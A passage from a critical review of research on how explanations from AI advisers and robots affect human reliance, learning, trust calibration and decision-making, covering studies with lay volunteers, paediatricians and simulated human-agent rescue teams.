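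The type of explanation affected how often people followed the predictions (p = 0.03), and people followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they were given explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). The insulin experiment had the same pattern, but with 15 people per condition instead of the 80 here. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, which did not happen. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

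Following an AI's advice more often can make people's decisions more accurate if the AI is right often enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate because they followed the AI more, not because they got better at spotting its errors. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. If a study reports only accuracy, readers could mistake this kind of improvement for better understanding.

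Some features of an explanation may help people reject wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested answers from a language model on 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or inconsistent explanations. People can check sources and contradictions, whereas the insulin explanations gave participants no independent evidence about the correct dose.

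### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

Contrastive explanations may be more useful for teaching people than for improving their immediate decisions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with an AI that was right about 71% of the time, then five more alone. The researchers analysed data from 628 people across five groups, more than the 548 they had calculated they needed to detect a small effect.

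One group saw ordinary explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Another saw explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one most people would make, as predicted by a model trained on other people's answers. One such explanation, for a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, was that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

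People who had seen these comparisons got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02) and 32% for those who had worked without AI. While the AI was helping, the two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy (56% and 58%). When the AI was wrong, both groups chose its answer 58% of the time. The comparisons could hardly have prevented this, because the alternative they mentioned was then also wrong.

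These results complicate the causal-rationale account. The ordinary explanations also gave reasons, such as how pilates builds strength, yet people who saw them did not learn significantly more than people without AI. Reasons may help most when they address a likely mistake. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because comparisons with a randomly chosen exercise led to 41% correct answers, and the difference from 47% was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

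The insulin explanations could do less to address misconceptions because, with only two doses, the alternative was always the other dose, whatever the participant had been thinking. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to be most valuable when there are many options and the likely mistake is harder to guess. They also measured a different kind of learning. Their participants had to make good choices without the AI, while van der Waa and colleagues' participants in Experiment I had to predict what the adviser would recommend.

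## Studies with clinicians and in simulated human-agent teams

In the insulin experiments, lay volunteers judged a fictitious adviser one decision at a time. Neerincx has also co-authored studies of experienced doctors and of people who share a task with a robot or software agent.

### What paediatricians wanted to know

In *Human-centered XAI* (2021), Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues designed explanations for a decision support system that suggests diagnoses in child health. Neerincx, the third of four authors, contributed validation and editing, while Schoonderwoerd and Jorritsma analysed the data. The team's method, DoReMi, has three parts: study the domain, find out what users require, then design and evaluate ways to present the explanations.

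The group used the medical literature to list 20 pieces of information that an explanation could contain, such as the evidence against a diagnosis or a comparison with similar patients. Six paediatricians, with an average of 18.6 years of experience, then read a fictitious case about a seven-year-old with symptoms of ADHD, and all six diagnosed ADHD. They rated how important each piece of information would be when they explained this diagnosis to a colleague or parent, and when a system suggested either ADHD or no abnormality.

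Whether or not the system agreed with them, all six clinicians wanted to know which patient information it had used, the evidence for and against its diagnosis, which other diagnoses were possible, how certain it was, what would make it more certain, and how well it had done on similar cases. Not all of them thought evidence against a diagnosis was important in their own explanations, but they all wanted it from the system. They said they valued such a system mainly because it would help them be more critical.

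The ratings were less useful for deciding what to leave out. For the system's explanations, 80% of the median ratings were above the middle of the scale, and every item got the top rating from at least one doctor. The group designed screens for all 20 items, though a doctor could hardly read that many during a consultation, and the group itself warns that too much detail can lead to over-reliance. Asking each doctor to pick five items would have been more informative, because the ratings let doctors mark everything as important.

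### From needs to design patterns

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues made 12, and for each they described what the user needs to know and gave an example screen. They also explained their reasons where the design wasn't obvious. One pattern, for example, is for a doctor who needs to know why the system suggested ADHD and not something else. The doctor selects the other diagnosis, and the system shows the rules that separate the two, with the patient's scores beside the thresholds. This is a rule-based contrastive explanation, as in the insulin study, but here the user chooses the alternative.

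The pattern for certainty was originally ICM, the confidence measure from the 2018 and 2020 papers, and showed the probability that the diagnosis was correct. The group replaced this with a five-step scale in words because a probability could confuse people. A doctor might read 50% as a random guess, or assume that anything lower means another diagnosis is more likely, which need not be true when there are many possible diagnoses.

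The same six doctors then judged the 12 screens in a printed booklet. Every screen had a median understandability rating of at least 4 out of 5. One doctor did not understand the screen for asking "what if" questions. Another did not understand the table of the system's past successes and errors, which the doctors overall rated as the best guide to the system's accuracy. The researchers report "relatively strong consistency" between the importance ratings in the two studies, but the average difference was 0.85 points on a five-point scale, which is large when most ratings are 4 or 5.

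No participant used a working system or had to deal with wrong advice. The article concludes that the explanations support decision-making and trust calibration (matching one's trust in a system to its reliability), but its evidence is six doctors' opinions of pictures of screens. Elsewhere, the group acknowledges that subjective evaluations can only estimate such effects, and it planned to test a prototype. The doctors' opinions could well be misleading. In a 2021 medical triage study that did not involve Neerincx, summarised in TU Delft's *J.S. van der Waa*, health professionals called the explanations useful afterwards but had made little use of them during the task.

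### Disclosing information and clarifying it

Explanations may have different effects when a person and a machine work together over time. Verhagen (2026) examined this in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis that Neerincx supervised. Neerincx also co-authored the framework and every experiment described below.

The framework separates transparency, which means disclosing information, from explainability, which means clarifying it. A rescue robot is transparent if it reports that it is going to search the kitchen. It is explainable if it adds that its sensors have detected two people there. Without the reason, a teammate can guess why the robot chose the kitchen, but may be wrong. The framework therefore predicts that people will know more about an agent that explains itself than about one that only discloses information.

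### Whether interdependence changes what explanations do

Verhagen tested this online with 72 people, who had ten minutes to find eight victims in a simple computer game and carry them to safety with a robot. The robot had four versions, and each participant worked with one:

- The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot reported what it was doing and what it had found.
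- The explainable robot also gave reasons.
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and sent fewer messages in the last five minutes.

Each participant played two games that differed in interdependence, meaning how much teammates rely on each other. In the low-interdependence game, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue. In the high-interdependence game, they had to rescue all eight in a fixed order, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each game twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which victims it had found.

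| Robot | Correct answers, low interdependence | Correct answers, high interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

With low interdependence, people knew significantly more about all three communicating robots than about the silent one. With high interdependence, they knew significantly more only about the explainable robot than about the silent one (p < 0.05). Verhagen suggests that people who depend on a robot already pay attention to it, so only explanations add much to their knowledge of it.

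A simpler possible reason is that participants remembered what the robot had told them. Three of the eight questions differed between the two games. In the high-interdependence game, two of these three asked which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and the explanations contained the answers. When the explainable robot asked for help with an injured adult, it added that it was "forbidden to carry critically injured adults", whereas the transparent robot only asked for help. The gap of 12 percentage points between these two robots is about one question in eight.

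Participants' behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that interdependence matters. People with a silent or transparent robot carried out a larger share of the rescues when interdependence was high, while people with an explainable or adaptive robot showed no significant increase. This could mean that explanations help teammates divide the work. But the robot's version had no significant effect on people's share of the rescues within either game, so the evidence is still weak.

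Participants trusted the communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better. Adding reasons to disclosure did not significantly improve either rating. People left more of the victims they had found to the adaptive robot than to the transparent one (p < 0.05), although they rated their trust in the two about equally.

High interdependence also lowered trust and team performance and raised the average workload rating from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. Verhagen acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of depending on a robot from the effect of working with a worse one, because the robot was less capable in that game.

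### Trust after a mistake

In another rescue game, Verhagen studied whether working jointly affects trust calibration. He split 80 participants equally between four kinds of team. In the first, the person and the robot could each do everything alone. In the second, they had separate roles, with the robot clearing obstacles and the person carrying victims. In the third, joint action was optional but four times faster than working alone, and in the fourth it was required.

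The robot gave advice three times about approaching rain. Its second piece of advice, to carry on, was wrong, and participants who followed it lost ten points in heavy rain. The robot then apologised and explained its error. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each round. The last column below is derived from the reliance rates in the thesis.

| Team | Trust after correct advice | Trust after wrong advice | Trust after correct advice again | Correlation between trust and the robot's accuracy | Followed the wrong advice |
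|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 | 12 of 20 |
| Separate roles | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 15 of 20 |
| Joint action optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 | 15 of 20 |
| Joint action required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 | 18 of 20 |

Trust stayed significantly below its starting level only in the teams with joint action. This was reasonable, because by then the robot had been right only two times out of three. Trust also correlated more strongly with the robot's accuracy in these teams, which Verhagen treats as first evidence that joint action makes trust calibration more accurate.

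The correlation is a limited measure of calibration. The robot's record was the same for everyone (100%, then 50%, then 67%), so the correlation measures how closely trust followed this fall and partial recovery, not whether people trusted the robot the right amount. A group that trusted it far too much throughout could still have a high correlation. Losing points may also have affected trust, since more people lost points in the team where joint action was required than in the independent team. However, the number of people who lost points did not differ significantly between teams (p = 0.19), and trust fell least in the team with separate roles, where 15 people lost points.

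People's behavior differed from their ratings. The reliance rates imply that 17 of the 20 people in one joint-action team and 19 of the 20 in the other followed the third piece of advice, compared with 16 in each of the other teams. Their trust had not fully recovered, but they were at least as willing as the other teams to follow the robot's advice. However, the advice was to take shelter, which a cautious person who distrusted the robot might also have done.

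### Whether explaining consequences makes people take responsibility

A third experiment concerned moral decisions in a simulated fire, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue someone. A software agent estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the participant, who could overrule this division at any time. All 72 participants worked with two versions of the agent, a cautious one that handed over decisions rated above 3.5 and a more autonomous one that handed over only those rated above 5.

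One group of participants saw the agent's estimate without an explanation. Another saw how much each feature of the situation, such as the number of victims, had contributed to the estimate. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw consequences overruled the agent significantly more often than either other group (p < 0.05 for both comparisons), mainly because they made more decisions themselves.

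Verhagen concludes that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when agents explain potential consequences. Participants did take on more decisions, but they could also have done so because they distrusted the agent or were alarmed by the bad outcomes shown. They rated how morally responsible they and the agent were, but the researchers report these ratings only as part of a combined score for human control. The explanations had no significant effect on that score (p = 0.17). Of the 22 participants interviewed, five who had seen consequences gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking a decision back, but so did four who had seen feature contributions.

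The type of explanation also did not significantly affect how much participants said they agreed with the agent, though it changed how often they overruled it. Ratings and behaviour did match for autonomy, as participants said they agreed more with the cautious agent and overruled it less.

Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the two agents differed, although the cautious agent left 71% of decisions to them and the more autonomous one left 19%. With the more autonomous agent, participants took back only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought a person should make. Being able to intervene was therefore not enough to make people do it, and a designer who wants people to make the sensitive decisions should probably have the agent hand those decisions to them by default.

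### The firefighting robot

Firefighters usually steer their robots by remote control, which is hard when smoke blocks the camera. Verhagen and colleagues therefore developed TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching). The robot proposes three destinations, the operator chooses one, and the robot drives there by itself. A map and a chart explain the proposals by showing, for example, how long each trip would take and how close each destination is to a door or victim.

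Four lay people steered a small robot through rooms made of moving boxes, using TEAMS and a joystick. The camera image was blurred, and waste bins stood in for victims. The participants valued TEAMS highly and crashed less with it, a median of 0.5 times compared with 3 with the joystick. But they found a median of 33% of the victims with TEAMS and 75% with the joystick. Another 26 lay people watched recordings of both systems and rated TEAMS worse than the joystick for workload, situation awareness and usability.

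The only practitioner in the test was an expert who watched the recordings and gave an interview. An expert can point out features that would fail in a real fire or that crews would not use, but one person's opinion can't show that firefighters would work better with TEAMS. The test also can't show whether the explanations helped, because the robot moved differently with TEAMS than with the joystick.

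### What experts and realistic tasks add, and what they cost

Practitioners were more useful at the design stage, where they supplied knowledge of the work that lay volunteers could not have. Firefighters wanted the robot to navigate by itself, but said they could recognise objects without its help and wanted to keep explicit control. The paediatricians asked for the system's record on similar cases, which the insulin explanations did not include.

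Schoonderwoerd and colleagues studied only six doctors and ran no significance tests. Even when all six agreed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar doctors who would agree runs from 54% to 100%. That interval assumes a random sample, but all six worked in one region of the Netherlands.

Realistic tasks can include time pressure, shared work and being let down by a teammate, all absent from the insulin experiments. They also make it harder to isolate an explanation's effect, because teammates' abilities, roles and workload can change together. Verhagen's larger experiments had realistic features but no expert participants, because the researchers recruited mostly through universities and personal contacts. Firefighters have experience of burning buildings, so they may need different information from an agent, or less of it.
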